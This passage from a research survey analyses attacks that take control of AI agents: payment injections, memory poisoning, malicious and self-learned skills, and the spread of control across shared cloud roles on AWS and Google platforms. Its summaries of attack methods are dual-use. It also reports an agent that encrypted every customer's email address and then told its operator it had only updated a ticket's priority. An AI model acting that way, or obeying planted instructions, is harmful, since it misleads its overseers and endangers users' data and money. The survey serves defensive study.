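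ResGate also records the purpose of a request but doesn't check it. The code uses only the category, the action and the person's identity, so a maintainer with permission to use the GPU could train a personal model on it. The code doesn't check quantity either, so permission to consume a service covers any number of calls unless something else limits them.

A check on each tool call can cover some of this, because it examines what the agent is about to do, whatever prompted it. Mellafe Zuvic's ScopeGate, for example, checks the account in a payment against a list that the operator wrote and the model can't influence. In a replica of a WhatsApp payment assistant, two inexpensive models, GLM-4.5-Air and GPT-4o-mini, each tried to pay an attacker's account in all ten of their trials, and ScopeGate refused every payment.

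A much larger test supports this. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) replayed 4,371 attacks from a public contest that offered $6,500 in prizes for tricking an agent at a simulated bank. The attacks were run against 14 models, with and without a check on each transfer. The check follows a specification from Uchibeke's company. At the levels where the bank allowed payments to some recipients but not others, the agents made 140 forbidden transfers in 76,842 runs without the check and none in 69,297 runs with it. More than 25,000 permitted payments still went through.

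Half of the forbidden transfers came from two of the 790 contest sessions, so the figure of 140 is less reliable than it looks. The figure of zero is more useful, though it depends on someone having written the right policy. *APort Vault* also warns that a permitted payment does not prove that the task behind it was legitimate. At one level, 62.6% of the attackers' messages got all 14 models to pay the approved recipient. Such a payment would not be counted as a forbidden transfer, even if the attacker gained from it.

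Newer models resist some attacks without help from an outside check. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) reports a test of Claude Opus 5.5 and a Claude Haiku model as operators of a cryptocurrency wallet, in 20 runs, 12 of which contained an injection. The agents did not follow most of the injections. But both models proposed a deposit to a fraudulent service, which an outside check refused, and Haiku tried to follow two more injections before a safety filter blocked it. The agents knew they were in a test environment, which may have made them more cautious.

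### When the seller is genuine

Purchases are a difficult case because a seller can exploit an agent's spending power without lying about its identity. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) lists twenty classes of fraud against agents that spend money, six of which involve a genuine seller. Such a seller may deliver the service to the right customer but overcharge for it, and a list of approved recipients doesn't prevent this if the seller is legitimately on it.

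Asking a person to check every purchase is not realistic either. The median payment in the data was $0.007, and one human review cost about a dollar, or 143 times as much.

Current models often fail to notice such overcharging. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 models on 80 payment tasks using a client's money and simulated sellers. Nine models fell for a seller's trap at least once, mostly by paying twice or above the list price. Three models passed 79 of the 80 tasks. The estimated waste across these tasks and a set of research questions ranged from $21.0 per $100 with Claude Fable 5.2 to $70.8 with GPT-6 Luna, though this includes money spent on failed tasks and poor answers as well as losses to sellers.

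Both studies come from companies with a commercial interest in agent payments. Their examples still show why it matters who benefits from an agent's action, not only who requested it. The client asked for the purchase and owns the money, but the seller gets more of it than the client meant to spend.

### Influence over the choice of tool

An attacker can also cause harm by influencing which of an agent's approved tools it uses. When a server malfunctions, for example, an agent might read the server's logs to find the cause or shut it down at once. An administrator could have good reasons to allow both, but an attacker who made the agent too quick to shut the server down would interrupt service for everyone who depends on it.

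Earlier attacks of this kind altered tool descriptions. In *MemMorph*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) poisoned the agent's memory instead and left the tools unchanged. They placed three records among 300 ordinary ones. The three looked like normal working notes but biased the agent towards the riskier tool without openly ordering it to use that tool.

The experiments used three scenarios from each of three existing benchmarks, with 200 generated tasks per scenario. In every task, the agent should have preferred a safe tool over a hazardous but legitimate one. An attack counted as successful if the agent chose the hazardous tool. The success rate across ten models ranged from 50.5% to 85.9% and was highest for Claude Opus 4.1.

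This measure includes any risky choices the agent would have made without the planted records. Such choices may be rare for at least some models, since weaker attacks in the same tests sometimes succeeded less than 10% of the time.

The attack's success rate fell by only about ten percentage points on average when the records reached memory through conversation instead of direct access to the store. It fell more as the memory filled up, but with 2,000 ordinary records in the store, the attack still succeeded 43.1% of the time using three records that nobody had renewed.

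Three defences helped, but the agent still chose the hazardous tool in 69.8% of tasks with a classifier trained to spot malicious text, 65.8% with a filter for unnatural wording, and 54.9% with a second language model that reviewed the memory for suspicious entries.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues give the attacker a considerable advantage by assuming that it knows how the memory software rewrites what it stores. This is realistic for open-source agents but less so for private ones. Most of the ten models are also more than a year old. Each test ended with a single choice of tool, so a person or a later check might have stopped the action. *MemMorph* argues that such oversight is only a partial remedy, because the agent can retrieve the same records again during a similar task.

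A per-call check would catch this only if its policy depended on the situation. A rule that allows the agent to shut down servers also permits needless shutdowns.

### Trend Micro's three demonstrations

The security company Trend Micro, publishing as TrendAI, built three agents with ordinary business jobs and used each agent's approved tools against its owner. In *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, Park calls this pattern "return-to-tool", after an older technique in which an attacker strings together pieces of a program's own code instead of adding new code. In each demonstration, the attacker only had to submit a support ticket or a document, as any customer could.

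| The agent's job | What it did instead | The access that made this possible | What TrendAI recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering support tickets | Posted login tokens and keys where the attacker could read them | Access to a table of secrets, and a flaw in a "read-only" database connection | Deny the agent that table |
| Setting the priority of support tickets | Encrypted every customer's email address, so that customers could no longer log in with it | Permission to change any part of the database | Allow only the operations the job needs |
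| Copying details from passport images | Put other customers' passport details into the attacker's own record | Access to every customer's record | Limit the agent to the current customer's record |

Park writes that nothing in such an attack is out of policy. That fits the passport agent, which had permission to read and write every record it touched. It fits the ticket-answering agent less well, because its owner had meant the database to be read-only and a software flaw allowed writes anyway. *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* explains that the company Datadog had disclosed the flaw in August 2025, but the faulty software was still available on Docker Hub, a public software library, where it had more than 100,000 downloads. TrendAI reported the software to Docker on 28 January 2026, and Docker later removed it.

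A flaw like this may have seemed harmless while only careful employees used the database connection. TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* argues that no employee would trigger it by accident, but that an agent may do so by following instructions in a ticket.

The other two demonstrations worked on several models. TrendAI repeated the encryption attack with six, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, all since replaced by newer models. For the passport agent, it tried 200 texts on each of 13 models, or 2,600 runs in all. At least one model from most major developers leaked some or all of the records in at least one run. This shows that the problem is widespread, but not how likely any one attempt is to succeed.

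All three systems were replicas, so no real customer lost data. Owners of a real database might be able to undo the encryption if they keep its logs long enough, since the logs can contain the attacker's passphrase, but a leak of passport numbers would be harder to undo.

Most of the recommendations in TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part III* bring the agent's standing authority closer to what its task requires. The attack works because the agent that reads an uploaded passport can see every record, while the customer who uploaded it can see only one. TrendAI reports no tests of how well its recommended controls work together.

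It also suggests that a person should approve bulk changes and other unusual operations. The approver needs to see the actual tool call, because an agent's account of its work can leave out the damage. After encrypting every email address in the database, the ticket agent told its operator only that it had updated the latest ticket's priority.

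## Control through installed and learned skills

Ana's team stores its release procedure as a skill, which her assistant follows whenever it ships a fix. An attacker who changed one step of that procedure would affect every later release without sending another email.

### How an agent finds and follows a skill

A skill is usually a folder containing a text file of instructions and sometimes scripts. *When Experience Becomes Instruction* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that agents load a skill in stages. The model reads the instructions once a task matches the skill's description, and opens the examples, reference files and scripts only when needed. A harmful instruction can therefore sit unused until a request matches the skill, although some malicious skills act as soon as the user installs them.

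A skill's scripts run on the user's machine with the user's permissions. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) contrasts this with MCP, where the code runs on a separately administered server.

A skill also carries more trust than a web page. Developers train models to ignore instructions in material such as web pages, but an agent is supposed to follow a skill because the user chose it. As a result, a step that would look suspicious in a stranger's email can look routine in a skill for releasing software.

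According to Snyk (2026), a skill for OpenClaw inherits the agent's access to the command line, the user's files, stored credentials, messaging accounts and memory. In early February 2026, anyone with an instruction file and a week-old GitHub account could publish a skill on ClawHub.

Installed skills are written by someone else, while learned skills are written by the agent itself. An attacker can use either kind to gain control of an agent or to keep it. If Ana installs a malicious skill from a registry, that skill gives the attacker initial control of her assistant. If an email has already hijacked the assistant, the attacker could have it alter the release skill, and the altered skill would remain after Ana deleted the email.

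*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) confirmed 131 malicious skills. The attacks it describes include planting additional hidden skills, which would remain after the user removed the one they installed.

A skill can also change without anyone touching the user's machine. In Snyk's technical report *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) found that 2.9% of ClawHub's skills relied on instructions or code fetched from an outside address, so nobody could check them in advance. The skill for Moltbook checked for new instructions every few hours. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that Moltbook's operator could have redirected the agents of 1.5 million users, though they do not accuse Moltbook of misusing this.

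### Malicious skills on ClawHub

Snyk called its study of skills "ToxicSkills", and people sometimes use the name for the attacks themselves. The largest known campaign on ClawHub is ClawHavoc, named by the security company Koi. Its skills were disguised as useful additions, such as a cryptocurrency tracker or a video summariser, and required the user to first install another program, which was an infostealer for Macs. According to The Hacker News (2026), 335 of the 341 malicious skills that Koi first found belonged to this campaign.

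Later counts are higher, but counts by different groups are hard to compare.

| Who counted | Where and when | Skills examined | Malicious skills | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Two other registries, January 2026 | 98,380 | 157 | 0.2% |
| Koi | ClawHub, early February 2026 | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Snyk | ClawHub, early February 2026 | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| Koi | ClawHub, 16 February 2026 | Over 10,700 | 824 | About 8% |

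Snyk's count of 76 is a minimum, because its researchers confirmed each case by hand and didn't have time to review everything their scanner flagged. Liu and colleagues used a stricter test, running 4,287 suspicious skills in a closed environment. They found that 762 did something worth investigating and confirmed 157 as malicious. Koi's count more than doubled in about two weeks, but ClawHub grew even faster, so the malicious share of its skills fell.

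Snyk reported in a blog post that 1,467 skills (36.8%) had at least one security flaw, a count that includes careless handling of passwords by honest developers. Its scanner flagged prompt injection in 2.6% of ClawHub's skills. Of the 76 skills confirmed as malicious, 91% combined prompt injection with malicious code. The post's headline is misleading because it gives the figures as 1,467 malicious payloads and prompt injection in 36% of skills.

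None of these figures counts attackers or victims. One account published more than 40 of the malicious skills that Snyk identified, and a single actor was responsible for 54.1% of those that Liu and colleagues confirmed. Download figures are not a reliable count of victims either, because Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that publishers can inflate them. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* reports that ClawHub removed a fake tool for managing skills on 3 February, but that a variant with nearly 100 installations was still available.

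### What remains after the user deletes a skill

Snyk's report supports the claim that malicious skills altered agents' memory files less strongly than Gadgil and colleagues' citation suggests. The report advises users to check their agent's memory and identity files because malicious skills can poison them, but it does not count the skills that did so or describe any of them.

VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes a skill called devinism, which presented itself as "the first AI religion". Its installer wrote reminders into two of OpenClaw's files, one that defines the agent's personality and one that sets its operating rules. OpenClaw loads both files whenever the agent runs, so the reminders could keep influencing the agent after the user deleted the skill. The skill's author called it a benign demonstration, and VirusTotal reports no harm from it, but a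 criminal could use the same access to weaken the agent's safety rules.

Other skills used conventional methods to keep access to the machine. VirusTotal describes a weather skill that tried to add its author's key to the list of keys a machine accepts for remote logins. This would work only if the machine allowed such logins and the author could reach it over the network. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that some early ClawHub skills set up scheduled jobs that stayed in contact with the attacker after the skill was gone. In these cases, the machine itself is infected, so cleaning the agent's files would not be enough.

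### ClawHub's response

In February 2026, OpenClaw began sending every ClawHub skill to VirusTotal for scanning. It approved skills with a benign verdict, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. According to The Hacker News, it also rescanned every active skill daily to catch any that had turned malicious since publication. Daily scans help less with a skill that fetches its instructions from elsewhere, because the result depends on what the outside address serves at the time of the scan.

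Unit 42 studied ClawHub between February and May and found five malicious skills that the scanners had not blocked. Two delivered infostealers, and a third carried malware that both of ClawHub's scanners had missed. The remaining two made money from the agents themselves:

- One posed as an adviser on financial products. It made the agent recommend links that paid the skill's publisher, who could change the list of products at any time.
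- The other had agents pool their cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet. The operator bought a new token at the lowest price before the agents received any, and could sell when outside buyers mistook the agents' activity for real demand.

The financial adviser skill is a particularly clear case of takeover. Its publisher kept control over what the agent recommended without needing the user's password, and a malware scanner would have little to detect.

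OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts that Unit 42 had named. In June it added an NVIDIA scanner that looks for hidden instructions, and a card for each skill describing its function and origin. In its announcement, OpenClaw conceded that skill files deserved their reputation for being insecure. According to IT Brief New Zealand, a system called ClawScan now assesses each skill using the results of three scanners and the skill's origin and moderation history. The NVIDIA scanner's findings cannot block a skill by themselves.

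### How a false success becomes an example

Some agents save a record of each successful task, including the request and the steps that fulfilled it. They later retrieve similar records as examples to imitate. If Ana's assistant once found a rounding error by comparing two invoices, it might start the same way the next time it gets a similar request.

A false success is a record of work that never happened, or one that labels a bad shortcut as good practice. The agent can't remember what actually happened, so it can't tell a false record from a true one unless the software also stores where each record came from.

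*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o on a data analysis agent from MetaGPT, an open-source framework. The attacker can't edit the agent's memory directly but can give it a document to read. The attack assumes that the agent runs code it finds in documents, keeps its records from one session to the next, and trusts them without checking their origin. The attacker also knows which documents the agent will read.

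The document made the agent build a store of 110 records. Of these, 100 described ordinary good practice and 10 recommended unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping data checks and marking the job as passed. Srivastava and He then gave the agent 12 ordinary requests. For each request, the software retrieved the three records closest in wording and the three closest in meaning, and merged any duplicates.

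Across 12 requests, the software retrieved 48 records, of which 23 (47.9%) were false. False records made up only 9.1% of the store, so they were retrieved about five times as often as they would have been by chance.

This result covers only what the agent retrieved. Srivastava and He also conclude that the agent adopts the unsafe shortcuts, but they don't report how often. Their sample was small, and they wrote the requests and records themselves. The attack also supplied the hundred ordinary records, so the false ones weren't mixed in with a real user's history.

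The assumption about running code matters even more, because running code lets the attacker infect the machine directly, as in Cisco's demonstration on Claude Code. Srivastava and He propose that agents sign each record after completing and checking a task, then ignore any record without a valid signature, but they did not test this defence.

### Skills that agents write for themselves

Newer systems condense many records into a written skill, which the agent stores separately. Deleting a bad record may then leave the skill derived from it unchanged.

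*SkillJack* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested two such systems, SkillX and Anything2Skill, with poisoned records that described harmful actions as routine work. A language model judge flagged 98.5% of these records as malicious, but only 11.4% of the skills that SkillX wrote from them. For Anything2Skill, the figures were 100% and 44.4%. Condensing the records removed much of what made them look suspicious. After the researchers deleted the original records, 80.0% of the attacks still succeeded.

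The study counted an attack as successful when the system selected a skill for a later task and the study's detectors classed that skill as a policy violation. The success rates were 56.2% on SkillX and 89.2% on Anything2Skill, but they don't measure how often an agent would have carried out the harmful action. One model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, wrote, selected and judged the skills.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues studied systems that learn from many people's sessions, where an attacker can contribute as an ordinary user. In each trial, 3 of the 30 records came from the attacker. SkillClaw, which shares its skills among users, wrote the attacker's behaviour into a skill in 546 of 600 trials (91.0%). Trace2Skill, which analyses each record separately before merging the lessons, did so in 369 of 600 (61.5%). A single malicious record was much less effective than three, because the systems look for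 recurring patterns. The researchers examined the text of the skills without running them and left two of SkillClaw's optional quality checks off.

A later test found both attacks much weaker. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SkillPoison*, tried each attack nine times on Trace2Skill and nine times on another system, AutoSkill. The systems rejected 24 of the 36 attempts. Only part of the behaviour reached a skill in 9 attempts, and the complete behaviour did in 3. The attack by Chen, Jiang and colleagues failed in all nine attempts on Trace2Skill. If its true success rate there were 61.5%, nine straight failures would happen by chance in about one of every 5,000 sets of nine attempts, so the two studies' settings or definitions of success must have differed in some important way.

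Zhang, He and colleagues had a reason to emphasise these failures, since they were proposing their own attack, which uses only real, verified successes. Suppose Ana's assistant correctly skips the slow tests for several changes that affect only a page's wording. If it learns that skipping the tests is how to release a fix, it will also skip them when the code has changed. The attacker selects successes that encourage such overgeneralisation.

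The attack succeeded in 95.71% of cases, but it assumes the attacker can choose which successes the system learns from and attach notes explaining why each one worked. An outsider who can only send Ana an email has no such access. Still, the result exposes a gap in the defence that Srivastava and He proposed, because the agent really did complete these tasks and so would sign the records. An agent could also overgeneralise in this way without any attacker.

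Most of these tests cover only a skill's text or its selection, but *EVOMAL* (2026) reports attacks that ran on six production coding agents, in which the agent wrote the harmful code into its own skill store and later read it back.

### Skills that are harmful in combination

An agent may follow several skills in one task, and what it writes down while following one can mislead it while following another. *Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) measured how often a set of skills could exploit this. It tested six models on four kinds of unwanted action: sending files out, running an outside program, deleting a file and falsifying the output. The agent performed the unwanted action in 512 of 690 attempts (74.2%), and the rate was above 50% for every model and every kind of action.

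With GPT-5.4, the attack succeeded in 84.3% of attempts when the researchers split the instructions among several skills, 17.4% when they merged those skills into one, and 3.5% when a single skill stated the goal openly. Merging also changed how the agent passed information between steps, so the comparison doesn't show exactly why splitting helped.

Users might not notice the attacks, because GPT-5.4's score on the checks for the original task changed by an average of only 2.6 percentage points while they were happening.

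Registries generally review one skill at a time. But whether an agent may delete a file depends on what the user asked for, and the reviewer can't see that request or the instructions the agent will already have received from other skills. Dong, Ma and colleagues cite an earlier study, CompoSkill, that found harmful combinations among skills that had each passed a scanner.

The agent can face the same difficulty if it decides from its own notes without going back to the request. Dong, Ma and colleagues prove a limit on how well any such decision rule can do:

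false-allow rate + false-deny rate ≥ 1 − TV

The false-allow rate is how often the rule permits a forbidden action, and the false-deny rate is how often it refuses a permitted one. TV, the total variation distance, measures from 0 to 1 how much the agent's information differs between cases where the user permitted the action and cases where the user did not. If the notes look the same in both cases, TV is 0 and the two error rates add up to at least 1. The agent can avoid every forbidden action by refusing everything, including what the user wanted.

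Going back to the original request avoids this limit in principle, but telling GPT-5.4 to check its files against the request only lowered the attack success rate from 84.3% to 59.1%. It also made the model much worse at legitimate work. On 72 tasks with no attack, the share of checks passed fell from 86.7% to 56.3%. This defence still left the decision to the model, and Dong, Ma and colleagues did not test a separate permission check on the action itself.

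The attack also assumes that the malicious skills are already available to the agent and that the attacker knows roughly what the task is. Each trial covered a single task, so the 74.2% doesn't measure lasting control. But the skills would stay installed and could affect similar tasks until someone removed them.

### Copied skills and attacks outside research

Criminals copy skills, mostly to use them as bait. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that Zenity Labs had found attackers cloning skills and later adding code to steal credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads. A review of the first version could have found nothing wrong, because the harmful code was not there yet.

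Another campaign began in July and was still active in late November. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes supposedly improved copies of popular coding-agent skills that installed an infostealer on Windows machines. The company AIR Security counted 487 public code repositories that still contained the malicious files on 26 November. Of these, 413 were forks (copies of other repositories). Twenty of the 487 belonged to real developers and had received the files through a stolen GitHub token. One of the skills was still listed on the registry skills.sh, where it had passed three security audits.

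Stealing a private skill for its value would be a different crime. A company's skills may describe how it prices its products or tests its software, and an infostealer that copies an agent's whole folder could take them along with the keys. There seems to be no published case of someone stealing private skills for their value. Learned skills appear to have been poisoned only in research so far. Criminals probably find it easier to publish a malicious skill and wait for people to install it than to influence what an agent learns from its own work.

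## Spread from one agent to others

A malicious skill affects only the agents that load it. An attacker who controls one agent may be able to reach others more directly, because companies often run several agents in one cloud account and let them share permissions, storage or work.

### Four links between agents

Suppose Ana's company runs three agents in the same account. A public chatbot answers customers' questions, an invoice agent works with billing records, and a coordinating agent divides larger jobs between the other two. Control over the chatbot could spread in four ways:

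- Through a shared cloud role. A role is a set of permissions that a program takes on while it runs. If the chatbot's role also covers the invoice agent's data, anyone who obtains the chatbot's credentials can reach that data.
- Through shared memory. If both agents load notes from the same store, an instruction saved by one can redirect the other.
- Through shared code. Several agents may run the same skill or software package, so a harmful change to it affects them all.
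- Through trusted messages. The invoice agent may do whatever the coordinating agent asks, even if the request began as text from a customer.

A planted note or message works only if the second agent's model acts on it. If the agents share a role, the attacker can copy the invoice agent's records without involving its model, so training the model to resist prompt injection would not help.

A shared role also exposes well-protected agents to the failures of weaker ones. Suppose ten agents each have an independent 2% chance of giving up their credentials in a year. If each agent's role can access only its own data, that data faces a 2% risk. If every agent's role can access all ten agents' data, the risk to each agent's data rises to 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%.

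### AgentCorruption

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a platform from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, for running AI agents. On 8 October 2026, security researchers at Zenity Labs published an attack on it that they call AgentCorruption. Cornelißen (2026) explains that anyone who could chat with one public agent could obtain its AWS credentials with a single message, and then reach every AgentCore agent in the same account and region (a geographic group of AWS data centres).

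AgentCore runs each agent in its own small virtual machine, which keeps the agents' programs apart. Inside each machine, a service supplies temporary credentials for the agent's role. This is usually safer than storing a permanent key in a file, where an infostealer could copy it. But the agent's tools could also reach the service, and a stranger could influence how the agent used those tools.

The researchers built a simple agent with a ready-made tool for web requests. When they asked in the chat for its credentials, the agent retrieved them and sent them to the researchers' server. The attack also worked with a tool for running commands. Zenity therefore places the failure "at the platform level, not the tool level".

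The credentials worked outside AgentCore too, so the researchers could use them from their own computer. From then on, nothing the first agent's model refused to do would have mattered. The only limit was the role, and the one that AWS attached by default covered all the AgentCore resources in the region. With it, the researchers could:

- download other agents' code
- read users' private conversations
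- call internal agents that were never meant to be public
- change other agents' memory
- retrieve keys for the outside services that agents connect to

Even when a public chatbot's task was only to answer a question about opening hours, the default role gave it standing access to other agents' secrets. The virtual machines kept the agents' programs separate, but the role let each agent access the others' stored data.

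Cornelißen considers only the first step new, because cloud security teams have known for years what a stolen credential and a broad role can do. A narrow role of its own would have limited the damage to that agent.

The demonstration doesn't show how often the first step would work elsewhere. The researchers chose the agent's tools. A company's chatbot might have no tool that can make such a request, or its model might refuse to make one.

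### Expired credentials and altered memory

The stolen credentials expire within hours. An attacker could have asked the public agent for new ones, but closing that route would have left the attacker without working credentials once the stolen ones expired.

The researchers wrote entries into other agents' long-term memory that made those agents fetch instructions from an outside address before every answer. An attacker could therefore keep changing what the agents did even after losing all access to the AWS account. Users would still think they were talking to their company's own agent.

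An attacker who writes directly to the store can take over agents that never read a malicious email or web page. Even an agent that is careful about what it saves has no chance to refuse the entry. It can still decline to follow the entry after loading it, but the tests in *Bad Memory* suggest that whether it does depends heavily on the model and the attacker's goal.

Narrowing the role prevents new memory entries only if it removes the permission to write them. It doesn't delete old entries, though an automatic time limit might. Unit 42 set memory retention to 30 days in an example deployment, but a planted instruction could last longer if the agent repeated it in newer notes.

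### An earlier finding on the same platform

Unit 42 had described a similar problem, which it called Agent God Mode, in April 2026. It studied AgentCore's starter toolkit, which sets up everything a new agent needs, including its role. The roles the toolkit created gave each agent broad access across the whole AWS account.

Unit 42 assumes that an attacker has already compromised one agent, whereas Zenity also showed how an attacker could do this through a chat. The two findings may concern the same default role, since both describe access to other agents' code and memory, but Unit 42 found that the access extended across the account, while Zenity describes it as limited to one region.

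Unit 42 reports that the role allowed an agent to read or alter any other agent's memory, but the attacker first needed the identifier of the memory store. The same role allowed the agent to download other agents' software packages, and the researchers found such an identifier in one of them. The agent could also download packages belonging to programs in the account that had nothing to do with agents.

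An attacker could also gain permissions that the first agent did not have. AgentCore agents can run code in a separate code interpreter, which has its own role. The agents' default role let them use any interpreter in the account, so an agent with limited permissions could act through an interpreter with broader ones. It could also call a more privileged agent in the same way. This is another case of Hardy's confused deputy, with the interpreter or the second agent as the deputy.

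AWS told Unit 42 that the automatically created roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to its documentation that the roles are meant for development and testing.

The warning doesn't change the roles customers already have. Mitigant's *AgentCore or AgentSore*, from June 2026, argues that organisations that missed the warning remain exposed, and reports that users should now move from the starter toolkit to a newer tool. Mitigant sells attack simulations, including one of this attack, so it benefits if the problem seems widespread. Unit 42 does not estimate how many customers used the default role for real work.

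### From the first report to a narrower role

Unit 42 and Zenity both sent reports to AWS in the same winter, according to Unit 42's disclosure record and Cornelißen's account of Zenity's.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 November 2025 | Unit 42 reports the toolkit's broad roles to AWS |
| 25 December 2025 | Zenity reports that an agent's credentials are accessible |
| 12 January 2026 | Zenity reports how far the default role reaches |
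| 28 January 2026 | AWS gives Unit 42 clarifications about its findings |
| 14 February 2026 | AgentCore moves to a stricter version of the credential service, which all newly deployed agents use |
| 25 February 2026 | AWS tells Zenity that it is working on the underlying cause, but the default role stays the same |
| 12 April 2026 | AWS closes Zenity's first report as "informative" |
| 22 June 2026 | Zenity checks again and finds the role's permissions unchanged |
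| 29 September 2026 | Zenity finds a much narrower role |
| 8 October 2026 | Zenity publishes AgentCorruption |

AWS made the first step harder about seven weeks after Zenity reported it. AWS changed the role sometime between the June and September checks, five to nine months after the January report.

By 29 September, the default role no longer let an agent call other agents, read private conversations or retrieve keys from AWS's store of secrets. AWS had also narrowed other permissions.

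### Whether this was a vulnerability

AWS disputes this. Cornelißen reports that an AWS spokesperson told CSO Online and The Next Web that the research showed "expected and documented behavior".

There is a reasonable case for this view. Programs in the cloud are supposed to be able to obtain credentials for their own role, and the role granted only its written permissions. Nobody broke the encryption or bypassed a permission check. Customers could also replace the default role with a narrower one, which would have confined the damage to a single agent.

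AWS added its warning about the default roles only after Unit 42's report, so "documented" is weaker support than it sounds. The warning also informs only the developers who read it, and the people whose conversations were exposed could not choose which role the developer used.

AWS's general advice on agents also counts against the old default. In a post on its security blog, AWS argues that effective security depends on fixed controls outside the agent that limit its tools, operations and data, and that nobody can bypass by manipulating the model. A cloud role is such a control. The researchers in AgentCorruption never exceeded the role's permissions, but these were so broad that the role protected very little.

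The platform can have behaved as designed, as AWS says, even if that design was unsafe for a public agent, as Zenity says. Their disagreement is about who should have fixed it. AWS was in the better position to do so because it could change one default, while each customer would have had to notice the problem and write a new role. The narrower role also suggests that the default never needed many of its old permissions. However, AWS did not admit that the default had been a vulnerability by changing it, and a provider may have good reason to change a default slowly if existing customers' agents depend on it.

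Relying only on the stricter credential service would also be unwise. On 29 September, the day Zenity found the narrower role, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported separate flaws in AgentCore's development kit that could let attackers run commands in its sandboxes and reach AWS credentials. There may be more such routes, and a narrow role limits the damage from all of them.

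At its Las Vegas conference, AWS then went further and previewed separate identities for individual agents, spending limits for models and rule checks for agents, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2 December 2026). Separate identities should make it easier to give each agent only the permissions it needs, but someone still has to choose those permissions. Two agents with separate identities but the same broad permissions would be as exposed to each other as before.

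### Rogue Agent on Google's platform

Google has had this problem as well as Amazon. In July 2026 the security company Varonis published a finding called Rogue Agent about Dialogflow CX, Google's platform for building conversational agents. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent*, reports that a single edit permission was enough to create the rogue agent, and that one compromised agent could take over every other agent in the same project, Google's unit for grouping cloud resources.

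| | AgentCorruption | Agent God Mode | Rogue Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, set up with the starter toolkit | Google Dialogflow CX |
| What the attacker starts with | A chat with one public agent | One agent that is already compromised | One edit permission |
| How far control can spread | Agents in the same account and region | Agents in the same account | Agents in the same project |

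Rogue Agent requires permission to edit an agent, which strangers who can talk to a public chatbot don't normally have. It is therefore more useful to a dishonest employee or someone who has stolen a developer's account. Companies may let a contractor or junior colleague edit one agent in the belief that this affects only that agent, and Rogue Agent shows that this belief could be wrong.

In all three cases, the spread stopped at the boundary of the account, region or project. Developers generally choose these groupings for billing or convenience. Keeping a company's public chatbot and invoice agent in separate accounts would have limited each attack, even with the default settings, unless someone had given one account access to the other.

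All three findings are demonstrations by security companies. There seems to be no public report of criminals using any of them against a real organisation.

### Messages that one agent trusts from another

Agents that work together have to exchange messages, even if they have separate roles and accounts. An agent can check which agent sent it a request, but this doesn't show where the request originated. If the coordinating agent at Ana's company has read a malicious email, its message to the invoice agent may contain the attacker's instruction even though the sender is genuine.

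In a separate study, Unit 42 tested this on a sample application that AWS publishes for training. In the application, a supervisor agent passes work to three collaborator agents that help manage energy use. The researchers identified the collaborators and what they did, then delivered their own text to those agents and the agents' tools.

AWS suggested turning on Bedrock's built-in filter for prompt attacks, and Unit 42 confirmed that the filter could stop all of the attacks it had written. But attacks adapted to the filter might do better, as adapted attacks did in CAISI's tests.

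A filter examines text on its way to a model, so it might have caught the first message in AgentCorruption. It could not have stopped the researchers from downloading code or editing memory afterwards, because they did this with the credentials and sent nothing through a model. A narrow role would have stopped those later steps, but it doesn't prevent an agent from misusing its own permissions when another agent it trusts passes on a bad request.

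The theft from the Grok-linked wallet exploited misplaced trust between agents and required no shared role or memory. Making one agent ignore the other, as the payment bot's developer had once done, works when the two have no reason to deal with each other. The invoice agent can't ignore the agent that assigns its work, so it needs a way to tell what the original user was allowed to ask for, such as a record of that user's permissions that is sent with the request and that neither agent's model can alter.

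## Detecting a takeover and removing the attacker

Ana may first notice a takeover through something minor, such as her accountant asking for papers that the assistant has apparently already sent. By then the attacker's text could have been in the assistant's memory for weeks, and other agents may have copied it. Unless someone traces the mistake back to that text, nobody can be sure they have removed it.

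### What investigators need to reconstruct

To explain one action, an investigator needs Ana's request, the content the assistant read while working on it, the memory and skills the harness loaded, the exact tool call, and the identity the assistant used to make it. The request shows whether Ana chose the address herself. The investigator needs the memory to tell whether the mistake came from an injection in today's email or a note saved last month, since only the note will cause the same mistake tomorrow.

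*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to set out what a report on a compromised agent should contain. According to the paper, the report should cover every read and write to memory, the tools the agent could have used and those it did use, and the person or agent that delegated the task. It should also give the identity behind each tool call, because an agent may act with its user's permissions or under its own account.

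In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined what records OpenClaw keeps. They installed a February 2026 version on a virtual machine, copied the disk after each action, and compared the copies to find which files had changed. The most useful record was the session transcript, which holds the conversation and the agent's tool calls.

| What the investigator needs | What OpenClaw keeps | What may be missing |
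|---|---|---|
| The request | The user's messages, with times and sometimes the sender's identity | A fresh request, if a scheduled job started the work |
| The content the agent read | The output of each tool | The exact prompt that the model received |
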